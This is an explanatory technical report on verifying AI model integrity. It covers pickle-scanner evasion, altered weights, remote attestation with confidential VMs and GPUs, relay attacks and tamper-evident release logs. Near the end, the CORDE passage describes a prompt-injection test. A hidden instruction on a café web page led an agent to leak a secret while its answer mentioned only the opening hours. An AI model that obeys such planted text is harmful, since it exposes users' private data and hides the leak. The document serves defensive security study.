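People have been finding ways past PickleScan for some time. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner had missed. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that PickleScan first checked whether a pickle was valid, while Python carries out the instructions as it reads them. A damaged file could therefore run its malicious code before Python reached the damaged part.

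*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, August 2025) identified 22 routes by which common AI software loads pickles, and existing scanners completely missed 19 of them. In June 2025, JFrog reported three more flaws in PickleScan, two of which made it stop with an error on files that PyTorch would still load. The maintainers fixed all three on 2 September, in version 0.0.31, and JFrog published the details in December. Any file that an earlier version reported as clean is worth rescanning with a current one. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* counts 58 published flaws in PickleScan since 2025. None is on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

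Fixing a scanner closes particular gaps but doesn't solve the general problem. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested PickleScan and ModelScan on 3,000 malicious files made with three new methods, and both scanners missed every file. PickleScan caught all five examples of an older trick that its developers had made a fix for, but only 7 of 57 files based on functions that Liu and colleagues had found. On a small sample, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked files made with two of the three new methods as suspicious.

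Qin and colleagues tested the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner managed to scan:

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan caught every attack it scanned here, but none in the test by Pradhan and colleagues a few months earlier. This is presumably mainly because the attacks were different, although the two groups may also have counted PickleScan's milder warnings differently. A miss rate from one set of attacks can't safely be used as 1 − s in the formula, because a real attacker can choose a method that the scanner detects poorly.

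Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, has the opposite problem. It accepts only functions on a safe list. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) recommends this approach for blocking malicious files. In this test, Fickling flagged harmless files about as often as malicious ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a file was malicious.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces how a pickle would use each function, then uses a language model to assess whether that use looks malicious. The results are impressive, but Qin and colleagues also assembled the test set, and DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when they substituted a different language model. Most inspectors will be reading logs from the older tools anyway.

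### Large scans of Hugging Face

Qin and colleagues also collected Hugging Face's own verdicts on 8,859 files from popular repositories. The platform labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Another 685 pickle-based files had no valid scan result.

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Two came from a campaign that hid a remote-control program for Windows after the weights. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that malware scanners look for.

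At first the hidden programs did nothing. Days later, the attackers changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked and started the program. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated malicious templates in the laboratory, and these attackers used them against real users. A clean scan of the original template would not have shown the clinic group whether a copy downloaded after the change was safe.

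Nobody has a reliable figure for p, the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face. Five repositories in 3.27 million isn't that rate, because Düzgün's scan found malicious GGUF models, and the credential-stealing repositories that JFrog discovered the same week worked in another way.

### Why no scanner recognises altered weights

A malware signature works because copies of a malicious program share a pattern that harmless programs lack. Altered weights have no such pattern, since any number of the right type is a valid weight and developers legitimately change billions of weights when they adapt a model for a new job. Two attackers who wanted a model to give the same false answer about a drug dose could make entirely different changes.

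A scanner also can't determine what a weight does by inspecting it, because each of the model's answers depends on a huge number of weights at once. Liu and Tsai's edited model, which gave "hot" as the opposite of "hot", passed every statistical test they tried. Running a model can reveal changed behaviour, but only if someone happens to ask a question whose answer has changed.

A model-file scanner will therefore pass a safetensors file with altered weights, which is correct under the scanner's rules because the file contains no code. A file-integrity monitor would detect changes made to the clinic group's copy after approval, unless someone had excluded the model folder. The clinic group would need the developer's signed hashes to detect changes made before the download.

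## Remote attestation, step by step

A list of signed hashes exposes altered weights only if somebody compares it with the files the server loads, and the program that compares them usually runs on the same server. Remote attestation reduces this weakness by having a chip sign the measurements with a key that the server's ordinary software can't reach. A checker outside the server then decides whether the measurements are acceptable.

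Suppose the clinic group moves its model into a *confidential virtual machine*, a whole virtual computer running inside a TEE. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The TEE should prevent the host's operating system and the hosting company's staff from reading the virtual machine's memory. The clinic group encrypts its weights before uploading them and keeps the key on a computer in its own office. The server receives the key only after showing which software it is running.

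### The roles

Birkholz and colleagues define the roles in such a check. These five do most of the work:

| Role | Task | Who fills it for the clinic group |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The virtual machine, with the server's processor and GPUs |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should give | The clinic group for its own software, NVIDIA for the GPU firmware |
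| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the reference values | An online service such as Intel's, or software in the clinic group's office |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The key service in the office |

One organisation can fill several roles. If the hosting company supplied the virtual machine's firmware, published the reference value for it and ran the verifier, the clinic group would again be taking the company's word.

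The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *background-check model*, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer checks a candidate's references. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, gets a signed result and presents it to any relying party. The passport model saves work when many parties need to check the same server, but each has to decide how old a result it will accept. The clinic group has only one key service, so the background-check model suits it well.

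### One exchange

The virtual machine needs the key every time it starts. On an Intel server, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine's firmware while loading it. Each program then measures the next one and extends the result into a register, as with a TPM.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves its encrypted memory.
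3. The key service in the office sends a nonce.
4. The virtual machine hashes the nonce together with its new public key. It then requests a report from the processor that contains this hash and the measurements.
5. A small Intel program outside the virtual machine signs the report, because the virtual machine can't produce evidence that outsiders can verify. The signed report is a *quote*.
6. The virtual machine sends the quote, the certificates and its public key to the office.
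7. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to Intel's main key, which it already has. It confirms that Intel hasn't revoked any of the certificates and that the signature on the quote is valid.
8. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. It also confirms that debugging is off, since a debugger could read the virtual machine's memory.
9. The verifier hashes the nonce with the public key it received and compares the result with the hash in the quote.
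10. The key service applies the clinic group's policy. It might refuse a genuine server with the right software because the processor lacks a recent security update.
11. If the policy allows it, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
12. The virtual machine recovers the key, decrypts the weights and loads them.

If any of steps 7 to 10 fails, the server gets no key. This follows Birkholz and colleagues' default, under which the relying party does not trust a server until a valid result satisfies its policy.

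Anyone can download the clinic group's weights, so withholding the key to them doesn't keep them secret, and a dishonest server could run another copy. The clinic group gains more by withholding the key to its patient records in the same way, because a server without that key has no records to summarise. Birkholz and colleagues list both uses.

The nonce shows that the chip signed the evidence recently, but the measurements may be much older. If the virtual machine started in February and somebody changed the contents of its memory in May, a quote from June could have a fresh signature on February's measurements.

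### Binding the session to the evidence

Step 9 is easy to leave out, and the other checks pass without it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open design for serving models confidentially, explains the attack this allows. An intruder who controls the network between the office and the server passes the nonce to the genuine virtual machine, receives a genuine quote, and forwards it to the office with the intruder's own public key. The certificates, signature, nonce and measurements all pass, but the office encrypts the weights' key for the intruder.

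This is a *relay* attack. It requires no flaw in the chip, only control of the connection and access to one machine that would pass the check.

The remedy is to put the public key into the evidence before the chip signs it. Intel's quotes have a 64-byte field for data that the virtual machine chooses, which is exactly the length of a SHA-512 hash:

field = SHA-512(nonce || public key)

If the intruder substitutes another public key, its hash won't match the one in the quote, and the office stops. The intruder also can't get a quote with the matching hash from the genuine virtual machine, unless the approved software lets outsiders choose what goes into the quote's hash field. The same binding protects the prompts that staff send later, if their computers encrypt them with a key tied to the quote.

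Binding shows that the private key is inside a genuine machine running the approved software, but that machine might not be the one the clinic group leased. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about company laptops. A manufacturer can vouch that a laptop is healthy, but the company may want to admit only the laptops it owns. The clinic group could record the identity of its leased processor and accept evidence from no other. This check would matter if someone ran the approved software on another genuine machine, in a building where they could tamper with the hardware.

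### Adding the GPUs

The processor's evidence covers the virtual machine, but the GPUs do nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Each GPU has its own firmware and memory, and exchanges data with the processor over a connection that the host could tap. The processor's quote would look the same whether or not the GPUs had genuine firmware.

Checking only the GPU's evidence isn't enough either, according to Intel (2026), because software inside the virtual machine manages the data going to the GPU and sets up the encrypted channel to it. If the host controlled that software, it could read the prompts before they reached the GPU.

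The checking software in the virtual machine therefore examines each GPU before using it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstruct the procedure for NVIDIA's H100:

1. The software collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from its driver.
2. It replaces the chain's main certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then verifies the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
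3. It obtains the GPU's signed report, which contains 64 measurement records, and checks the signature.
4. It compares the measurements with NVIDIA's signed reference values.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

Intel's verification service can handle both sets of evidence. It checks the processor's quote itself, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns one signed token with both results. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs, just enough for the clinic group's server. The token gives one overall result for the GPUs, followed by details for each, including the firmware version and whether debugging is off. The clinic group should keep these details, because the overall result won't do much to show what changed between two dates.

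The principle is the same with AMD's SEV-SNP. The checker needs AMD's signed report for the virtual machine, NVIDIA's evidence for the GPUs, and proof that the two belong together. Otherwise, somebody could combine a good processor report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. The software inside the virtual machine provides the link, since the processor has measured it and it communicates directly with the GPUs.

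### Two evaluations of the technology

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, reports a test of the whole procedure on Google Cloud. CENSUS had early access to virtual machines with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU. Intel's combined service did not yet work there, so CENSUS linked the processor and GPU checks by hand. Its server put the hash of a new certificate into the processor's quote, and the client then requested the GPU check over a connection secured with that certificate.

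The basic procedure worked. The difficulties were mostly with the reference values:

- **Intel's signing program.** CENSUS rebuilt it from published source code and got the expected hash.
- **The virtual machine's firmware.** Google supplied a tool for checking the measurement but not the source code, so outsiders could confirm that the firmware was Google's without being able to read it.
- **The TDX module**, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from the host. CENSUS found no way for outsiders to rebuild it and had to treat its measurement as a black box.

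CENSUS also points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's signing key. Intel could therefore re-sign a tampered quote so that it passes every certificate check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the possibility means that an inspector who distrusts Intel can't get much assurance from TDX.

Using an online verifier adds another party to trust. CENSUS found and reported a non-malicious bug during its tests, and it recommends comparing the values in Intel's token with those in the original quote. It also says the processor's measurements have to cover the driver in the virtual machine, because the GPU's report doesn't and a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted channel to the GPU.

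Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the GPU's confidential mode. They could study only part of it directly, because only the driver's kernel module had public source code. In one experiment they read about 4.2 million positions in the address space of the GPU's control registers, as a malicious host might. In normal mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode only 1,042 did, or 0.02%, but NVIDIA doesn't document what these contain.

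They also found information leaks. The host could see unencrypted details about the commands passing between the driver and the GPU, which sometimes revealed a command's type. The time a transfer took gave some indication of its size. NVIDIA does not encrypt data in the H100's own memory because it assumes that opening the chip package to read it is impractical.

These are mainly threats to confidentiality. The paper reports no way for the host to change the weights or forge a measurement, and commands altered by the host would fail the GPU's integrity checks. This is fairly reassuring for anyone checking which model is running, though nobody outside NVIDIA has been able to examine the closed components properly.

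### The weights arrive separately

Even if the processor and all eight GPUs pass every attestation check, the results may not identify the model, because the virtual machine usually starts from a small disk image and fetches the 140 GB of weights after the measurements are complete.

Some systems deliberately keep the model separate from the program that loads it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a general-purpose loader that contains nothing specific to one model, so the same program can serve many models and rarely needs to change. This also keeps secrets out of the image. But the loader's measurement is then the same whichever model it loads, so an inspector who checks only the image can tell that an approved program loaded a model, but not which one.

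The clinic group can close this gap by putting its manifest of 30 hashes into the image, so that any change to the manifest changes the image's measurement. The loader hashes each weight file and stops if any hash differs from the manifest. Someone who checks the measurement and has read the loader's code then knows which weights the loader accepted.

This works only if the measurements cover the manifest and the loader. Intel's initial measurement normally covers only the virtual machine's firmware, while later registers cover the kernel and its start-up settings. Those settings can include a hash of the read-only disk that holds everything else. A checker who compares only the firmware measurement would miss a changed loader. *OpenPcc* relies on measurements of the firmware, kernel and application code in its security analysis, but lists only the firmware measurement among its prototype's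 checks, so it is unclear whether the prototype checks the others.

The loader also has to hash the same copy of the weights that it uses. The host controls the disk, so it could supply the approved files for hashing and different ones for loading. The loader should therefore copy the weights into the virtual machine's encrypted memory, then hash and load them from there.

Another option is to leave the image general and extend the hash of the weights into a register before loading them. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this on a software imitation of a TPM, with a short stand-in for the model. When Sokolov changed the stand-in, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. With this approach, a new model doesn't require a new image, but the loader accepts anything, so the protection depends on somebody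 checking the register. Sokolov notes that not all systems measure the model.

The chat template, adapters, system prompt and launch settings should be measured too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this approach for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score applications. The design measures the model, scoring rubric and prompt template, then signs a record that links them to a hash of the application and to the resulting scores. With this record, an appeals board could check that the agency used the declared rubric without making the rubric public, but could not check that the scores were fair.

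### Who holds the key

The key service has to be at least as secure as the server it checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the customer's administrator account can edit the policy and release the key to themselves. A key service on the owner's own machine, like the one in the clinic group's office, avoids this, but the owner has to write or obtain software that checks evidence correctly. Running the key service inside a TEE as well is the hardest option to build, and the paper reserves it for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

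The paper is a reference design and contains no performance figures. It is most useful on the mistakes that would undermine the scheme. Everyone who relies on the loader should be able to read its source code and rebuild it to the same hash. The key service should refuse images in debug mode. The owner has to remove the measurements of retired images from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old image with a known flaw, pass attestation and use the flaw to extract the key, which is another form of downgrade.

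CENSUS discusses an alternative in which the virtual machine seals the key with its own virtual TPM, so that only the same software can recover it. The server could then restart without contacting the office, but the clinic group could no longer revoke access by withholding the key, which is one of the main reasons to have a key service.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, is a format for tying weights to approved hardware and is meant to standardise such policies. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and the organisation running the key service both sign a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements. The key service must also be set in advance to trust a particular manifest, because an attacker could write another and sign it with different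 keys. The server must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it is supposed to stop answering and erase its key.

Siddique ran the public demonstration twice. The program released a key when given the approved measurement and refused when given a different one. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, with no model or TEE. The format's 91 automated checks also passed, but they use made-up certificates and don't verify GPU signatures. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in two commercial clouds. For now, outsiders can use the demonstration to confirm that the program's logic works, but they need to run their own test on real hardware.

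### What it costs

*OpenPcc* has the most useful measurements for the clinic group. Its prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 in an Intel confidential virtual machine. Collecting and verifying the combined evidence took about 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 seconds the first time. The user's computer then checked the resulting token in 1.5 milliseconds.

The prototype reuses each token for five minutes instead of repeating the long step for every request. The server could answer about 200 requests one after another in that time, so the step adds an average of roughly 10 milliseconds per request. The median delay before the first word of an answer was 6.7% longer than with the same serving software without TEE protection. The largest increase was 28.9%, for very short prompts sent one at a time. A 70-billion-parameter model spread over eight GPUs may behave differently, because the GPUs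 also have to exchange data with each other.

The prototype's policy accepts processors that Intel classes as "OutOfDate", meaning that they lack current security updates. This is convenient for a prototype, but a hospital should probably refuse such processors or allow only a short grace period.

Attestation can also prove that a particular check ran on an answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source *guardrail* (a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and answers) inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The evidence contains the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the agent's answer. In their tests, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the evidence and the answer. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing the evidence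 took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE needed more memory.

Two limits of the study matter to an inspector. The agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's ordinary interface, so the evidence didn't cover the model's weights. And one of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a valid proof that the guardrail ran doesn't prove that an answer is safe.

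Schnabl and colleagues applied remote attestation to safety tests with *attestable audits* (2025). As Bicakci describes it, the tests run inside a TEE, which signs evidence of which model was tested, under which conditions and with what results. A regulator wouldn't have to trust the organisation that ran the tests. Jin and colleagues add that users can then confirm that the model answering them is one that passed. This would connect an approval to a running system, although a new version of the model would need a new audit.

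### What commercial services offer

Most customers of commercial model services get no signed evidence about the machine that produced their answers. A few services provide it, but mainly to protect users' privacy.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from Apple's devices, goes furthest in letting outsiders inspect the software. According to *OpenPcc*, devices verify attestation evidence before sending a request, and Apple publishes the software images in a public log. But outsiders can't fully rebuild those images, and Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys and runs the service. Google's Private AI Compute also uses attestation, but Google doesn't publish the source code or the finished programs. Anthropic has published its design but not an implementation that others can run.

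Microsoft's confidential inferencing service on Azure seems closest to what the clinic group would want. Bicakci reports that the service runs a language model in an Intel confidential virtual machine, and that a publicly verifiable policy specifies the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt.

Key binding stops an operator from attesting one server and sending traffic to another, but only for customers whose software checks the evidence in each session. An auditor who checks one session learns little about the service everyone else receives.

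The clinic group may do better by renting a confidential virtual machine with GPUs and running its own model. It would then control the image and the reference values, and depend on the cloud company mainly for the hardware and virtual firmware.

### When the evidence doesn't match

Most failed checks will probably have a dull explanation. These are some of the likelier ones:

| What failed | Possible harmless cause | First step |
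|---|---|---|
| No result arrived | The verifier was overloaded, or the nonce expired while it waited for NVIDIA's service | Try again with a new nonce |
| Certificate check | The checker has an old certificate or revocation list | Download current ones from the manufacturer |
| Nonce or public key | The virtual machine restarted partway through and made new keys | Repeat the exchange from the beginning |
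| Virtual firmware | The hosting company installed an update | Get the supplier's signed reference value for the new version |
| Kernel or disk image | The clinic group's own engineers updated it | Find the approved change and rebuild the image |
| GPU | A new driver, or a faulty section of memory that the GPU has switched off | Compare the reported versions with NVIDIA's release notes |

Sokolov calls evidence "expired" if it is too old to rely on, and "contested" if it is authentic but contradicts the reference values. Trying again is often enough to resolve expired evidence, but someone has to explain contested evidence, because the chip has recorded something that nobody approved.

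An inspector should investigate in order, starting with the signature and certificates, because the measurements can't be trusted if anyone could have written them. The next things to check are the nonce and the public key. If the wrong public key appears again on a second attempt, somebody may be intercepting the connection. After these checks, the inspector should work out which measurement differs, use the event log to find the component responsible, and look for a matching entry in the patch history.

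If there is a matching entry, the new reference value still has to come from the supplier or from a clean rebuild. An administrator under pressure to restore the service may be tempted to copy the unexpected measurement from the server into the approved list. If an intruder caused the change, doing so would approve the intruder's software.

The key service should withhold keys until somebody has explained the mismatch. It should also withhold them when no result arrives, because otherwise an attacker could get an unapproved server accepted by blocking the connection to the verifier. The clinic group can tolerate this rule because its staff can write letters themselves for a day. A service that can't stop needs a second approved server, preferably one that isn't updated at the same time as the first.

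Withholding a key doesn't stop a virtual machine that already has it. If a running server fails a later check, the clinic group should also cut off the server's access to patient records and save the evidence and logs before anyone restarts it. If an intrusion caused the failure, the clinic group has to replace every key the server held.

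## Tamper-evident logs

Saved logs help an investigation only if nobody has edited them. In an ordinary log file, anyone with administrator rights on the server can delete a line or change a version number without leaving a trace. A *tamper-evident log* lets readers detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Some AI companies use these logs to publish their software releases, and the same methods work for patch records and scanner results.

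### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the one before. If eₙ is the hash of the nth entry's content, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ || eₙ)

This applies the TPM's extend rule to a list that can grow for years. Changing an entry changes its hash and every later hash.

An intruder who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, which takes seconds. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else has a copy of a recent hash. If the clinic group wrote down h₅₀₀ in June, nobody can later alter any of the first 500 entries without changing h₅₀₀.

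Long chains are slow to check. To confirm that a particular entry came first in a chain of 1,048,576 entries, a reader who knows only the final hash needs the hashes of all the other entries, about 34 MB.

### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree*, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, reduces this to 640 bytes. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the *root*, remains.

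The clinic group's patch history had four changes after the approval, dated 10 March, 14 April, 27 May and 3 July. Suppose their hashes are 12, 34, 56 and 78. The toy hash from the TPM example joins two of these numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 97:

1. 12 and 34 make 1234, which gives 70.
2. 56 and 78 make 5678, which gives 52.
3. 70 and 52 make 7052, which gives 68, the root.

Suppose the hosting company keeps this log, and the clinic group has only the root and the entry for 27 May. The company can prove that the entry is in the log by sending two hashes, 78 and 70. The clinic group hashes the entry to get 56, joins 56 with 78 to get 52, and joins 70 with 52 to get 68. If somebody had changed the entry so that its hash was 57, the calculation would end at 71 instead of 68.

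Those two hashes are an *inclusion proof*. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the log adds one hash. Real logs also put one prefix in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that no one can pass off a pair as an entry.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. If the clinic group noted the root in late April, when the log had two entries, it has the number 70. In July the company reports four entries and a root of 68, and sends the hash 52 as proof. Joining 70 and 52 gives 68, so the longer log begins with the same two entries.

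The proof is a little longer when the old log doesn't fill a whole branch of the tree. After three entries the root was 72, which comes from joining 70 and 56. To check that the log with root 68 extends that one, the clinic group needs 70, 56 and 78 to calculate both roots. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

The log's operator signs each new root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a *signed tree head*. Readers keep the latest head and ask for a consistency proof whenever they get another. If the operator signs two heads with the same number of entries but different roots, anyone can use the two signatures to prove that the operator cheated.

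These proofs protect only readers who ask for them. Web browsers, for example, rely on public logs of website certificates, but Sachde points out that they don't check that every certificate is in the log. They accept the log operators' signed promises to include it, and require two promises to make cheating harder.

### Split views and rollback

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two deceptions that are possible even when every proof is correct. In a *split view*, the operator shows different logs to different readers. For example, the hosting company could show the clinic group a log that includes the latest BMC patch and show a regulator one that doesn't. In a *rollback*, the operator presents an old version of the log, with its genuine signature, to hide later entries. A reader who had kept a newer tree head would notice,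 but a first-time reader would have nothing to compare the log with.

One remedy is to have independent *witnesses* sign the tree heads too. Each witness stores the last head it signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. It also dates its signature, so readers can reject a head that is more than, say, a day old.

Requiring more witness signatures makes a split view harder to create, but it also means that fewer offline witnesses can stop the log. Suppose there are N witnesses and readers require k signatures. Two conflicting heads need k signatures each, so at least 2k − N witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If readers require three signatures from five witnesses, a single dishonest witness can be enough for a split view. If they require four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stops whenever two witnesses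 are offline.

The other remedy is to run the log inside a TEE. The program keeps the latest state in protected memory and signs only one history, and readers use remote attestation to confirm that the right program is running. Several machines usually hold copies of the state so that one failure doesn't destroy it. But an operator could start the same program twice and run two logs, each of which would pass attestation, so readers also need a way to confirm that they are all using the same log.

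| | Independent witnesses | Log inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Whom readers have to trust | Enough of the witnesses | The chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program |
| What can defeat it | The operator and several witnesses working together | A flaw in the chip, tampering with the hardware, or a second log |
| What can stop it | Too many witnesses offline | Too many of the log's machines failing at once |

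Witnesses would probably suit the clinic group better, because the hosting company has physical control of any TEE in its building.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a release log to restrict its own Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers, which handle requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. With attestation alone, a device could confirm that a PCC server was running software approved by Apple, but Apple could approve a special version for a few servers and nobody outside would know. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the log is meant to prevent this:

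1. Apple enters the measurements of each release in an append-only public log.
2. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attested measurements against the log.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.
4. Apple publishes the release's software images within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates are already available.

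A server running unlisted software can't decrypt anything the device sends. If Apple did list a malicious release, that release could process requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could inspect it. The log works partly as a deterrent, because Apple couldn't later remove the entry without detection, and a listed release that it never published would look suspicious.

The measurements also cover more than they would on an ordinary server, because PCC servers have no remote command line or debugging mode and can't load extra code after starting. The published images include two pieces of unencrypted start-up firmware, which Apple had not provided for any earlier product.

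In October 2024 Apple released a research environment that runs PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone can use it to list releases, verify the log's consistency, and download, start and modify a release. Apple also published source code for some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run code that its attestation doesn't cover, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes full control.

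Outsiders can't rebuild the images, so they have to search the finished programs for anything malicious. Because they run their tests on demonstration models, they can examine the software around the production model much more closely than the model itself.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where the servers use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an additional append-only ledger that lists every Google machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent manufacturers. Apple promised to publish all the software for these servers too, and Google Cloud describes the host software as open source. The protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer.

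### Google's and Meta's release logs

Google had a similar design before Apple announced PCC. Google (2023) describes Project Oak, an open-source system in which the user's device checks a signed endorsement of the server's software, verifies proof that the endorsement is in a public log, and confirms that the endorsement matches the attestation.

Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025, gives outsiders less to check. The security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it for Google. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a central Google system verifies the servers' attestation and decides which servers may decrypt requests, and the user's device relies on that decision. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle any requests, but only Google and auditors with access to its internal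 systems could verify whether someone had compromised a component.

The auditors also found several gaps in the instructions for checking the log. The instructions didn't explain how to recognise Google's genuine signing keys, so the check would have passed with an attacker's key. The example data omitted the check that an endorsement was in the public log. Some programs might also depend on configuration files that the log didn't track, a weakness already seen with Grok. Anderson and colleagues still judged that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, and that only Google as a whole could choose to expose user data. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

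Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages without Meta being able to read them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the release log. The WhatsApp app connects to a server only if Cloudflare has signed the server's measurements.

The log includes hashes of the models and system prompts, but Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the models and prompts themselves stay private. Outsiders can therefore see when a prompt changed, but not how. Even this would have helped them during the Grok incident of May 2025.

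Meta limits rollback by giving log entries expiry dates. Entries for virtual machine images last weeks, and entries for models last months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after a day.

Trail of Bits, the company behind the Fickling scanner, reviewed the system before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) counts 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The full report by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, includes five that concern the log:

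| Problem | What a dishonest Meta engineer could have done | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The app accepted proofs from any of Meta's logs | Entered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched | Fixed |
| Proofs never expired | Brought back an old release with a known flaw | Fixed |
| The server started even if a model or prompt failed its check | Loaded an altered model or prompt | Fixed |
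| Hashes of models and prompts left out the file names | Renamed files so that the server used the wrong one | Open |
| Nothing linked one log entry to the next | Rewritten the log's history, with Cloudflare's help | Open |

The clinic group's manifest avoids the renaming problem because it pairs every hash with a file name.

The lack of links between entries is more serious for anyone relying on the log. Cloudflare signs and dates each entry separately, so two readers must compare every entry to confirm that they have the same history. Hess and colleagues recommended adding a hash chain first and a Merkle tree later. Meta replied that an attack would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would need less trust in any third party. In the October 2026 edition of its paper, Meta still describes the log as "not a Merkle-tree-based transparency ledger".

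NCC Group also reviewed Meta's system, in a project that took 115 person-days (NCC Group, 2025). heise online's *Writing Help* reports that both audits similarly concluded that users have to trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare and its other partners.

Of the three logs, Apple's currently gives outsiders the most to check. Another company runs Meta's, which is an advantage, but the entries aren't linked, so readers depend heavily on that company's honesty.

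### CORDE: no disclosure without a log entry

A release log records which software runs, but not what the software does with people's data. An AI agent in a confidential virtual machine may need to search the web or query a database, and each request can reveal part of a private conversation. CORDE, which Shiina and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps user data inside the virtual machine unless the system has first logged exactly what it will send, to whom and why. They call this rule "confine or declare".

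The agent submits this declaration to a log in a separate TEE. It sends the data only after receiving confirmation that the entry is permanent, so it sends nothing if the log is unavailable.

To test this, Shiina and colleagues gave an agent a made-up secret and told it not to share it. They then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to include the secret in another web request, and the agent obeyed. Its answer to the user mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the log contained the full request, including the secret, so the user could find out about it.

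A dishonest provider might try to declare data in one log and show users another. To prevent this, each log in CORDE creates a fresh key pair inside its TEE, and the public key identifies the log. Each server running the model is tied to one log's public key and reports it during attestation, before the user sends anything. When users later retrieve their records, they check that the signatures come from the same log.

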